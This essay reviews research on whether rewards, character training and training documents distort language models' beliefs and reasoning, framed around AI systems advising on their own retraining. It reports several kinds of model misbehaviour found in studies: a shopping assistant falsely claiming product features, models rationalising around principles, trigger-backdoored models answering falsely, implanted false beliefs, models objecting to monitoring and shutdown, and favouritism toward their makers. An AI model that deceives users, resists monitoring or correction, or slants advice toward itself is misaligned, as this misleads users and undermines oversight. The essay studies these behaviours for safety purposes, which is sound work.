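Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and AI safety, doubts that humans are ready to grade answers to philosophical questions. Dai argues in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026) that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve. Dai would like humanity to spend a long time correcting such flaws before building extremely powerful AI.

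An account of good philosophical reasoning would let people find fault with an argument without already knowing the answer. Statisticians can do this when they show that a sample was too small or that a method tends to overestimate, even if they don't know the true figure. Philosophers have no agreed way to show that a consideration should have doubled the odds instead of multiplying them by 2.4. They don't even agree on how much weight to give intuitions about particular cases compared with simple general principles.

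The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Dai, wasn't sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" into a meaningful claim, and was encouraged by humanity's progress over the last three thousand years. Dai also thinks there has been progress, but finds it mysterious. A reader of Dai's earlier post, *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, objected that the study of what philosophy is and how it works is so broad that thinking hard enough about any problem leads to it.

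People can often do something well without a theory of it. Children, for example, learn to speak grammatically before anyone explains the rules. But native speakers mostly agree on which sentences sound right, so they soon correct a child who makes mistakes. Philosophers, by contrast, disagree on most of the big questions, and a company that has to decide about retraining this year can't wait for them to agree.

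Dai's other complaint is that human morality is, in practice, a kind of status game that discourages careful philosophy in most places. People care a lot about power and standing, but almost nobody mentions this when discussing AI safety or how to do good. This could distort belief, because someone who holds an admired moral view gains friends and invitations, and someone who questions it may lose them, whether or not the view is true. As with the advisers who earned commissions, sincere belief lets people collect the reward and still think well of themselves.

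Dai does not measure this effect. One commenter suggested that societies may have good reason to give philosophy low status, because theorising gets little done and the desire for status motivates people to do useful things. That may be true, but it wouldn't make their moral opinions any more accurate.

If Dai is right, philosophers get plenty of feedback, but most of it comes from other people and rewards agreement. AI systems are in a similar position. On a question like retraining, the approval of the people who score the answers may be the only feedback a system gets, because no experiment will ever prove those people wrong.

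## How training can change what a model believes

Approval can shape what people believe because they want others to like them. Raters' approval could also change what a language model believes, not just what it says, even if the model has no pride to protect and perhaps no self to deceive. On Mele's account, self-deception requires a motive that biases how the believer treats the evidence, but not a wounded ego or a mind in which one part lies to another. Mele had human desires in mind, but the advice about retraining is just as bad if something other than a desire biased it.

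### Motives without pride

At least four things could play the part of a motive in a model:

- Raters' tastes. Training rewards any slant that the people scoring the answers happen to like, and the model doesn't have to want anything.
- A learned goal. A model that pursues some goal across many tasks has a reason to favour conclusions that would protect the goal from retraining. This is the most demanding of the four, because the model must also connect the goal to the question.
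- A character. Developers train assistants to have a personality, and a character that takes pride in its good judgement might hold that others should listen to it.
- The developer's interests. A company profits if its systems sincerely tell customers that its products are safe. The staff don't have to plan this. They only have to mark down embarrassing answers more often than flattering ones.

A system's learned goals and its developer's incentives can bias its answers in opposite directions. If a system is asked whether AI systems should be consulted about retraining, a learned goal might incline it to say yes, while a developer that finds consultation slow and expensive might reward it for saying no. An answer that goes against the system's own interests therefore doesn't prove that the system is impartial.

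### From reward to belief

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the model processes text, to make high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why the model wrote them. Each weight moves according to how much a small change in it would raise the probability of those answers. Some weights affect phrasing, others affect which considerations come up and how much they count, and others store what the model takes to be true. Rewarding an answer can change any of them.

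Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out the size of the push for GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the model gives one of two verdicts with probability h, the average push towards that verdict is proportional to

h(1 − h) × (average reward for that verdict − average reward for the other)

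Training with rewards favors true answers only if the reward happens to track truth. It also changes the model less and less as the model's answers become unanimous, because the algorithm then has no differing answers to compare. If training settles a view early, later rewards for the opposite view may therefore have little effect.

The formula gives the strength of the push but not which part of the model gives way. In a toy version, three numbers decide how the model answers the retraining question. Let b be its belief in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that the answer is yes, so that 0 stands for 50% and negative numbers for less. Let w be how closely its answers follow its belief, and let u be a habit of saying yes regardless. The log-odds that it answers yes are

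x = w·b + u

A small increase in u raises x by the same amount. The same increase in b changes x by w times that amount, and the same increase in w changes x by b times that amount. Each small step of training therefore moves u, b and w in the proportion 1 : w : b. In the table, the model starts out sincere (w = 1, u = 0) and leans towards "no". Training then rewards "yes" until the model gives that answer 90% of the time.

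| Belief in "yes" before training | Belief after | How closely answers follow belief (w) after |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 68% | 1.15 |
| 27% | 47% | 0.11 |
| 12% | 13% | −0.68 |

The loosely held belief flips, and the model now believes what it says, though it says it more often than its belief warrants. In the middle row, the model's answers now hardly depend on its belief. The firm belief barely changes, but w turns negative, so the model has learned to say the opposite of what it believes. If honesty training held w at 1 and u at 0, the answers could change only through the belief, which would have to rise to 90% in every row.

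The exact figures mean little, because real models spread each of these quantities over a vast number of weights, and other training may keep some of them from changing. But the calculation suggests that reward changes a belief more easily when the model holds it weakly, as may well be the case for contested philosophical questions.

Something similar may explain motivated reasoning in people, though this is still a hypothesis. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that a person who survives a lion attack should learn not to visit lions. But seeing a lion is unpleasant too, and if the visual system learned from unpleasantness the same way, it would learn not to see lions. Alexander infers that reward trains the parts of the brain that choose actions and mostly doesn't train the parts that recognise things. Some tasks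 seem to involve both action and recognition. Checking for overdue taxes is an action, so dread can train a person not to check, and they never find out whether they are behind. Alexander suspects that thinking about politics is partly like this. One reader, quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, objected that the brain's learning parts aren't strictly reinforcement learners, because they learn to predict value and other parts act on the predictions.

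Steven Byrnes describes a similar loophole in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023). In his account, the brain's model of the world learns by predicting sensory input, so people don't see cash in an empty wallet just because they want to. But reward trains their choices about what to read and think about. Someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and come to believe it through ordinary learning. Likewise, an engineer enjoys imagining how a design could work and dislikes imagining how it could fail, so they stop looking for flaws early.

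Byrnes guesses that any AI able to direct its own thinking would have this weakness to some extent, and that removing it would cripple the AI's abilities. He also thinks the weakness may not matter much, because a smart enough system would see that accurate beliefs are useful and learn habits that correct for the bias. In people, he says, such habits develop where mistakes directly harm the person who makes them, which is why hardly anyone deceives themselves about whether they packed an umbrella. By that reasoning, the habits would form most slowly for questions like the one about retraining.

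In 2023 Byrnes wrote that GPT-4 couldn't direct its own thinking in this way. Newer models choose what to search for and which line of reasoning to pursue, so the loophole is probably open to them. They also lack the partial separation that both writers describe in the brain. A language model learns about the world by predicting text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the same weights.

### Playing a part and believing it

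Most experiments on whether training changes a model's beliefs have trained the model on example texts instead of with rewards. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black had models play ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical people of some era. For each character, they collected 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an invisible ether, and 120 false ones on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Because all 240 are false, any difference in how the model treats the two sets should come from the character.

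They induced the characters in four ways:

- A prompt described the character.
- The prompt contained up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life.
- Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Character training started from a short statement of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer in-character answers to its own usual ones, and then trained it on descriptions of itself as the character.

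For comparison, researchers also trained models on harmful data, mainly bad medical advice. Such training can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for belief inside the models using truth probes, which they trained on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones 1. They also tested behaviour. In one test, they made the model assert a false claim and then told it that many experts disagreed. In another, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

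Prompts and ordinary fine-tuning almost completely changed what the models said. With a prompt alone, the larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, stayed in character on every question about who it was, but its truth scores barely changed. The table shows what happened when training changed that model's weights.

| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
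| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful data | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model often withdrew a false claim while staying in character, much as an actor playing Darwin might. In 65% of cases, it stood by true claims that the character believed. Character training had a deeper effect and also made the model 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern truths.

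The harmful data changed the model's beliefs most broadly, with effects well beyond medicine. Truth scores rose most for statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible, while scores for neutral topics hardly changed. The 0.28 in the table covers only those most affected statements, so the comparison with character training somewhat exaggerates the difference. Still, the types of training ranked in the same order in a smaller model, and character training had less effect than the harmful data when Sturgeon and colleagues used the same amount of training for both. They suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, whereas the harmful data changes what the model believes about the world.

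Each of these shifts covers less than a third of the distance from false to true, and truth probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. But the two kinds of evidence support each other. Across the fine-tuned characters, the model stood by about 7% of claims with a low truth score and 27% of those with a high one.

Character training mostly uses examples of how the character talks, and together these may convey opinions that no single example states. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, tested this using a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy that one core belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts, copes and explains events. They prepared about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, for each of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites.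 They trained separate copies of ten models, each copy on one set of reactions, then gave every copy a questionnaire with one possible reply per belief.

The training data covered only immediate reactions, but on other questions, such as how to cope or why something had happened, the copies chose the reply that fitted their trained belief 31 to 41% of the time, up from 17%. Training on neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect, and a general shift towards gloom or cheerfulness explained only part of it. When Wu and colleagues presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts or as examples on a worksheet, at least half of the effect remained.

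During training, the prompt told the model that it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. When Wu and colleagues removed this prompt or told the model that it was a helpful assistant, the shift was still 44 to 88% as large. The training also affected unrelated tasks. Copies of the model trained to see themselves as incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as copies trained to see themselves as capable, when asked factual questions that both could answer correctly. When "I don't know" wasn't an option, both did about equally well, so the training had changed whether the models used their knowledge but not what they knew.

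It is less clear whether the copies truly believed they were incapable. Wu and colleagues used no truth probes, and a prompt describing the belief reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 comparisons. Prompts barely changed truth scores in the experiments on historical characters, so the copies may just have kept playing a role. In one model, correcting for how likely each reply was in a neutral context reduced the shift to about six points, and it no longer favoured the trained belief over similar ones.

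A developer could accidentally teach a model opinions while training its manner. For instance, training a model to respond with dignity when users talk about replacing it might also teach it that its wishes should count.

*When AI Says It Feels* (2026) summarises the work that comes closest to showing such a change in philosophical views. Chua and colleagues trained models on text containing claims of consciousness. The models then objected to people monitoring their reasoning, expressed sadness about being shut down, and claimed that they deserved moral consideration, though none of this was in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two openly available models.

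A model that says these things would probably also want some influence over its own retraining. But the evidence covers what the models said, not what they believed. Even if their beliefs did change, the change need not be motivated reasoning. Someone who became convinced that they were conscious could reasonably conclude that their interests matter. If they were not conscious, that conclusion would be an ordinary error.

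### Beliefs from documents

A more direct way to change what a model believes is to train it on text that takes the new belief for granted. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took 24 false claims and, for each one, generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assumed the claim was true. They trained a model on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages, and compared the results with those of prompting and of editing the model's weights directly.

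One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, then looked for the wrong temperature in its work. Models trained on documents usually relied on the false claims in such tests. They also kept most of their false beliefs when warned that their training had contained falsehoods and when debating another model. Extra reasoning made little difference, and one model noted that 350°F was the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

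Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This fits the idea that training changes loosely held beliefs more easily, though training on documents works differently from training with rewards.

Prompting also made false claims register as true on ordinary truth probes, but the models often abandoned those claims when challenged, so a probe reading alone is weak evidence of a lasting belief. Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and leave beliefs about how things ought to be for future work.

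In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), Sutradhar and Roger first trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document stated its fact in a special tag at the start, so that the model would learn to accept whatever new fact the tag contained. In simple tests with unseen facts, the share of answers that followed the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. They then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting as if the fact were true and never naming the prompt as its source, even in its visible reasoning.

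After training, the model cited the prompt less and held its position better when users pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger also searched the internal activations of the original and trained models for words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model showed clear signs of rejecting the false facts, while the trained model showed almost none.

The signs of rejection had disappeared after the training on documents, before the rewards began. So although the rewards appear to have changed what the model believes, they may only have removed the remarks that revealed its insincerity. Sutradhar and Roger warn that rewarding a model for passing a test so similar to their main one makes the results harder to trust. A developer who penalises every sign of insincerity would face the same problem.

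### Rewarding only the answer

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant before and after training on feedback that rewarded customer satisfaction. The assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see only the price. When the table showed that a cheap product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed it had the feature 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the table didn't show whether the product had the feature, the figure rose from 21% to 85%.

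To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

The index is 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. It rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had become confused about it. This resembles the middle row of the toy calculation, where reward weakens the link between belief and answer.

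But the shopping assistant was given the facts, so its belief could not change much. The models were also small by current standards, and training could have changed their multiple-choice answers along with their other answers.

Bottman and Oblomkov avoided some of these problems by reading a model's activations. Their model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. If it said that the conclusion followed, it always received a reward of b, even without a proof. If it said that the conclusion didn't follow, it received a reward of r, but only if it also correctly listed everything that did. When the conclusion doesn't follow, a model that gets this list right with probability p receives an average reward of p·r for answering honestly. One of their models started with p = 0.77, so with r = 1 and b above 0.77, it would get more reward on average by falsely saying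 that the conclusion followed.

When bluffing earned clearly more reward, the model learned to say on nearly every puzzle that the conclusion followed. Yet a probe that Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted before the reinforcement learning could still recover the right answer from the model's activations. The model was small and logic puzzles are very different from ethical questions, but this is good evidence that rewarding unchecked verdicts can change what a model says without changing what it believes.

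The model may have kept track of the truth because a valid proof earned a full point, more than an unproved claim, so working out what logically followed was useful whenever a proof existed. By contrast, a distorted view about retraining might not reduce a model's reward anywhere else.

Ordinary post-training also seems to leave a model's knowledge of simple facts largely unchanged. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, swapped activations between true and false statements to map where models stored facts such as which country a city is in. In one family of models, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher. The direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones also changed little. But a model could still represent truth in the same way and change which claims it treats as true. The findings also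 may not extend to subjects where raters favor certain answers, since raters have no reason to prefer one location for a city over another.

### Which training reaches belief

So far, the clearest changes in belief have come from training on large amounts of text that consistently supports a claim. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues found that mixing in reactions from a different belief weakened the effect. Intensive character training also seems to change beliefs to some degree, as does some harmful training, even on subjects the data never mentioned. Prompts and light role-play mostly change what the model says, not what it believes. Rewarding a model for an answer has had the same result in experiments so far, but these used questions whose answers the model could look up or work out.

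None of these studies trained a motive into a model and then observed a change in its philosophical views. The documents about cakes and gravity supplied false conclusions directly, and the text about consciousness supplied a premise. Training had rewarded the shopping assistant for pleasing customers, which gave it something like a motive, but it was asked about product features. Nobody has yet shown whether a similar reward would change what a model believes about its own retraining.

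## Motivated reasoning observed in language models

Rewards can bias how a model reasons about a new question even when they don't change its beliefs. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Nikolaus Howe and Micah Carroll rewarded a model for one preference, then gave it written principles that called for the opposite. The model often kept to the preference and argued that the principles allowed it.

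### Arguing around the rules

Howe and Carroll trained separate copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, towards five behaviours. One copy learned to comply with harmful requests, such as for instructions on robbing a bank. Two learned to recommend either the safe or the risky option in a choice, and two to recommend either a reward now or a larger one later. Training took ten rounds, each with three steps:

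1. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer 16 times for each of more than 200 questions.
2. A scorer rated every attempt. For harmful requests, another copy of Llama rated how fully the attempt complied, from 1 to 10. For the choices, an attempt scored 1 if it recommended the favoured option and 0 if it didn't.
3. The training procedure took the best and worst attempts at each question and made the model more likely to write outputs like the best and less likely to write outputs like the worst.

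Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, nothing in the scoring asked for any particular kind of reasoning.

Howe and Carroll then tested each copy on about 60 new questions, using prompts that included principles opposed to its training. The more training a copy had received, the less it followed these principles. One copy, told to favour the greatest long-term benefit, recommended the immediate reward and wrote that it might not even need the larger one in a year. Another wrote that producing a racist essay would help society because angry readers would do more to fight racism.

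To measure this, a more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Its instructions explained motivated reasoning and listed signs of it, such as logical jumps and vague statements. The ratings rose over training in all five settings. As a check, one of the researchers rated 50 examples from a late round of one setting. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46, though in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. This is good agreement about what motivated reasoning looks like in text, but it doesn't show what caused the answers.

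The design gives evidence that the rewards caused the motivated reasoning, because each copy faced the same questions and principles after every round and only its history of rewards had changed. Copies had learned opposite preferences, and each distorted the principles to fit the preference it had learned, so a general tendency toward risk or bad behaviour can't explain the result.

However, the main prompt asked the model to give its view of the right answer before working through the principles, which could encourage it to make excuses. When the prompt simply told the copies to follow the principles, they complied more. Compliance still fell over training in most settings, and motivated reasoning usually rose, but less smoothly. Howe and Carroll also used a single small model and ran each experiment once. They doubt that a real developer would train a model entirely on examples that conflict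 with its later instructions, and they don't know what would happen if only 5% of the examples did.

Howe and Carroll stress that motivated reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning. Visible reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Faithful reasoning can still mislead, because the model may have been reasoning towards a favoured conclusion. In the retraining example, a faithful record would show the staff every consideration the system weighed and the slanted weight it gave to each.

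The experiment doesn't establish that its models were faithful in this sense. Howe and Carroll believe their tasks could be done without visible reasoning, so a copy may have settled on its answer before writing a rationalisation. Removing or altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed would help separate these possibilities.

Either kind of text can persuade a reader. When a copy of the original small model was asked to check whether answers followed the principles, it sometimes approved an answer shown with the reasoning after rejecting the same answer shown without it. A more capable model almost never made this mistake (0 to 2 cases in 60). This is reassuring when the reader is more capable than the writer and can check against written principles, but the staff asking about retraining have neither advantage.

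### Borrowed politics and one-sided essays

People often reason in ways that suit their politics, so several researchers have given models a political identity in the prompt to see whether the models do the same. Dash and colleagues (2025) assigned models traits such as a party affiliation or a gender. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) cite this work as evidence that personas can bias models in ways that resemble human motivated reasoning. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models that played left- or right-leaning social media users became more polarised about which messages they endorsed, especially when the messages used persuasion techniques. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that personas shifted models' answers on a forced-choice political test, and that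 larger models adopted a wider range of positions.

This is hard to interpret, since a model that plays a partisan well should answer like one. The prompts may have changed the models' answers without changing their beliefs, as with the historical characters that Sturgeon and colleagues tested.

Pate and colleagues repeated four experiments on political motivated reasoning, originally run on 8,558 people, with ten models that were not given personas. In one experiment, people read about an energy law after learning that they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which made them agree more with their party. Across the conditions of each experiment, the models' average answers never correlated strongly with people's. The highest rank correlation for any model was 0.53, and most were much lower. Several models declined to answer so often that no comparison was possible.

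But a model without a party has nothing to defend when a prompt mentions party loyalty. The result is a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for voters, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would reason fairly on a question where training had given it a bias.

A model can also acquire a slant during a conversation. Psychologists have long known that people who freely agree to argue for a view they oppose often move towards it, while people ordered to do so usually don't. The standard explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own opinion. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this effect in *Kernels of Selfhood*. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution, then asked it to rate Putin as a leader. They told it that the rating was an unrelated task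 and to use its broad knowledge instead of the essay.

The larger of two studies had 900 conversations. In half of them, GPT-4o was ordered to write a particular essay. In the other half, it was told that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table shows how favourably it then rated Putin, in standard deviations from the average.

| Essay | Ordered to write it | Offered a choice |
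|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.85 | +1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | +0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The essay had a very large effect with or without a choice, and offering a choice widened the gap between the two sides from 1.76 to 2.32. Another model rated the essays' quality, and differences in quality didn't explain the effect of choice.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey repeated the simpler study but sometimes had the user supply the essay. GPT-4o's opinion still shifted towards the essay when the user supplied it. They conclude that the model was responding to whatever text came earlier, and that nothing resembling a self is needed to explain this. Lehr and colleagues answer in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and they offer new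 data against the criticism.

Cummins and colleagues are probably right about most of the shift, which was large even when GPT-4o had no choice. They didn't retest the more interesting result, the effect of choice. But that effect might also come from the wording of the prompt, since turning an order into an offer changes the wording, and small changes of wording can affect a model's answers for no obvious reason.

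Writing an essay doesn't change a model's weights, so the new attitude lasts no longer than the conversation. It could still mislead someone. If the company's staff asked their system to draft the case for consulting AI systems about retraining, and then asked in the same conversation what it really thought, its answer might just repeat the essay. They would do better to ask in a new conversation.

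### Favouring themselves, their makers and AI

Developers often use one model to grade the answers of others, and many experiments have found that the graders prefer their own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, suspected a simpler explanation. A model that got a question wrong is probably also unsure which answer to that question is right, so it will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by guessing. As a control, they replaced the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any real favouritism should show up as the difference between the two cases:

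(chance that the grader picks its own inferior answer) − (chance that it picks another model's inferior answer)

In reruns of four earlier studies with this control, guessing and similar errors accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half the results were no longer statistically significant. On a reading test, for instance, a version of Llama 3.1 8B had picked its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time, but it picked other models' wrong answers even more often. Some favouritism remained. Gemma 2 9B picked its own inferior answers to open-ended questions 43.5% of the time, 22.9 percentage points more than it picked other models' inferior answers.

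Whether a model appears to favor its own answers can also depend on the measure. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models graded each other's answers to medical questions, and every grader ranked its own answer higher than outside graders did. One grader seemed unusually hard on itself by raw scores, yet ranked its own answer above 93.7% of its competitors. It marked strictly, so its low score for itself didn't mean that it rated other answers higher.

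A grader's scores may also depend less on who wrote an answer than on what the grader is told about the author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. When the researchers labelled material of matched quality as the grader's own or as someone else's, "self" labels raised scores and "other" labels lowered them, whether or not the labels were true.

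Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found something similar by accident. On its public website, GPT-4o matched nearly all the pleasant words in a list to "GPT" and the unpleasant ones to its rivals. When they used the same model through the API, the preference vanished, apparently because the prompt didn't identify the model. They then told the model which one it was, sometimes truthfully and sometimes falsely. The table shows the share of words that GPT-4o matched in favour of GPT, where 50% would mean no preference.

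| What the prompt said | GPT against Gemini | GPT against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about identity | 53% | 51% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the rival | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Researchers assigned identities to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then asked them for advice while posing as managers with decisions to make. One manager was considering a job applicant who had praised one model and dismissed another, and others were considering security software or a medical chatbot built on one of the models. The ratings favoured the option linked to the model's assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Telling the models to be neutral and unbiased only reduced this to 64.9% in the studies that tried it.

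This is one of the best designs in this literature, because the experimenters could assign the stake at random, as Klein and Kunda did in their quiz experiment. Being told "you are Gemini" gives a model a stake but no information about whether the software is any good. Lehr and colleagues argue that the models weren't just playing a role, since an instruction to be neutral should have changed the role. That argument is weaker than they suggest, because a model could follow its interpretation of the instruction and still write what an assistant called Gemini would be likely to write. The differences were also often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and both models are now old.

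In the preregistered study *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 newer models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 different prompts. They compared how favourably each company's models treated its own scandals and those of the other companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more lenient towards their own makers, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001 after correction for testing several companies). Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear sign of this.

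The scale runs from 0, meaning no partiality, to 1, meaning that a model always defends its maker and always condemns other companies. The models from xAI scored 0.15. A bias of that size would be hard to notice in any one conversation. In one exchange, a user showed Claude Opus 4.7 a blog post by a customer who had waited over a month for Anthropic to sort out a bill, and asked what to do about it. The model called this a service problem and advised keeping the subscription. That answer is reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only when many such answers favor the model's maker.

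Finke and Casper can't tell whether the developers caused this deliberately, by accident or not at all. Their results fit the worry that raters mark down embarrassing answers more often than flattering ones. The results would also fit ordinary error, if the model had been trained on more of its own maker's statements than of other companies'.

Ordinary error seems an even better explanation for the way models favour AI in general. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five investments, careers, fields of study or startup ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first. This isn't clearly a bias, because the prompts asked for the best options right now and nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list.

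The salary test is more convincing. It used 495 pairs of real American jobs matched on details such as occupation, state, industry and level, where only one job title in each pair involved AI. The AI jobs paid 2.7% more on average, but when the researchers swapped only the titles, the AI title raised the models' salary estimates by 10.2%. In a separate test, models overestimated how many qualifications AI courses award by about 28% more than they did for similar computing courses.

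Nothing here suggests the models had anything to gain. They may have absorbed enthusiasm for AI from the large amount of positive writing about it. Trabelsi and colleagues also mention training for agreeable answers and the models' identity as AI assistants as possible explanations. Researchers could separate these by testing the pretrained model, or by telling a model it is a human economist and seeing whether the bias shrinks. Whatever the cause, a system that overestimates AI salaries may also overestimate how much AI systems contribute to decisions about retraining.

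### When more reasoning makes models more honest

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means giving something up. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's work, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000. Models recommended honesty about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once. They recommended it more often after reasoning, and the effect generally grew as the reasoning got longer, up to 64 sentences, whereas people tend to become less honest when they have time to think. If models mainly used visible reasoning to excuse what they wanted to do, more of it should have made them behave worse.

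The arguments themselves don't seem to explain the improvement. Yuan and colleagues asked a second model to read the reasoning, with any statement of the decision removed, and predict the recommendation. The second model was correct about 97% of the time when the first went on to recommend honesty, but only about 53% of the time when it recommended deception, which is close to chance. Many of the texts that ended in deception read like balanced surveys of the pros and cons. Dishonest recommendations also often flipped when the researchers reworded the dilemma, ran the model again or added random noise to its activations, while honest ones mostly stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps because it gives the model more chances to move from an unstable answer to a stable one.

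This is good news about honesty, but it may be compatible with what Howe and Carroll found. Developers train assistants to be honest, so the stable answer in these dilemmas is usually the honest one. Howe and Carroll trained their models to prefer immediate rewards or to comply with harmful requests, and the models' reasoning ended up supporting those choices instead. Perhaps longer reasoning tends to move a model towards whatever its training favoured most strongly. If so, asking the system to think harder about retraining would make its answer fairer only if its training had favoured fairness on that question.

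The dilemmas also placed the burden of honesty on the person asking, so the models had no stake of their own. They tested what a model recommends doing when the facts are clear, so they don't show whether longer reasoning would correct a slanted view of the facts or of a philosophical question. The balanced surveys that ended by recommending deception are a reason for caution, because a reader who saw a fair summary of both sides might reasonably trust the verdict even though nothing in the summary had determined it.

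### Defending an answer and believing it

Visible reasoning can show how hard a model is prepared to argue for a claim without showing whether it thinks the claim is true. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked models about these separately. After each answer, the model rated how likely the answer was to be correct (its reported belief, b) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (its commitment, c), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between them is

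Γ = c − b

The gap is positive when a model is ready to defend something it doubts. Asad and colleagues used scenarios that pressured models to mislead without telling them to. For the two models that misled people most often, the average gap was positive for deceptive answers in all eight comparisons (0.03 to 0.31) and slightly negative for other answers. When shown their deceptive answers again in a fresh conversation, the models still reported less belief in them than in honest answers (0.16 to 0.56, against 0.77 to 0.81). These results look more like lying than self-deception.

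Training a model to prefer unethical choices increased its commitment to deceptive answers by about 0.1 but barely changed its reported belief. Similarly, rewards in the earlier experiments changed models' statements more than their beliefs. When readers compared two deceptive answers to the same question, they said 78% of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

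The results differed for some models that other researchers had trained to answer factual questions falsely when the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name, and correctly otherwise. Two of these models gave their false answers an average belief rating of about 0.85, close to the rating they gave correct answers. Asad and colleagues say the models behaved as though they believed what they had been trained to say. A sincere but deluded adviser would produce the same ratings. But the model also writes the rating, so training it to give a false answer may teach it to rate that answer highly without changing how it represents the facts.

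The same doubt applies to the copies of Llama that argued around their principles and to the agents in *Trilemma*. Even if such a model stood by its reasoning when nothing was at stake, it could be either deceiving itself or following a well-learned habit of agreeing with itself.

Most of the experiments that gave a model a motive used small models or roles assigned in a prompt. The studies of large commercial models found slants that the researchers hadn't introduced, but couldn't trace them to a motive. A stronger experiment would train a capable model towards one answer to a contested question and a copy of it towards the opposite answer, then compare their reasoning and beliefs. Measuring the beliefs would require evidence other than the text the two models write.

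## Whether interpretability could detect the distortion

A lie detector for language models looks for a gap between what a model says and what it believes, and a sincere error has no such gap. Suppose again that a motive has raised the retraining system's probability of "yes" from a fair 45% to 55%. A lie detector can't measure this difference, because the 45% may not exist anywhere in the system.

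If an AI adviser believes its own false claim, even a perfect lie detector would classify it as honest. To catch the error, researchers would have to find either a representation of the truth that remains in the model or the process that produced the false belief.

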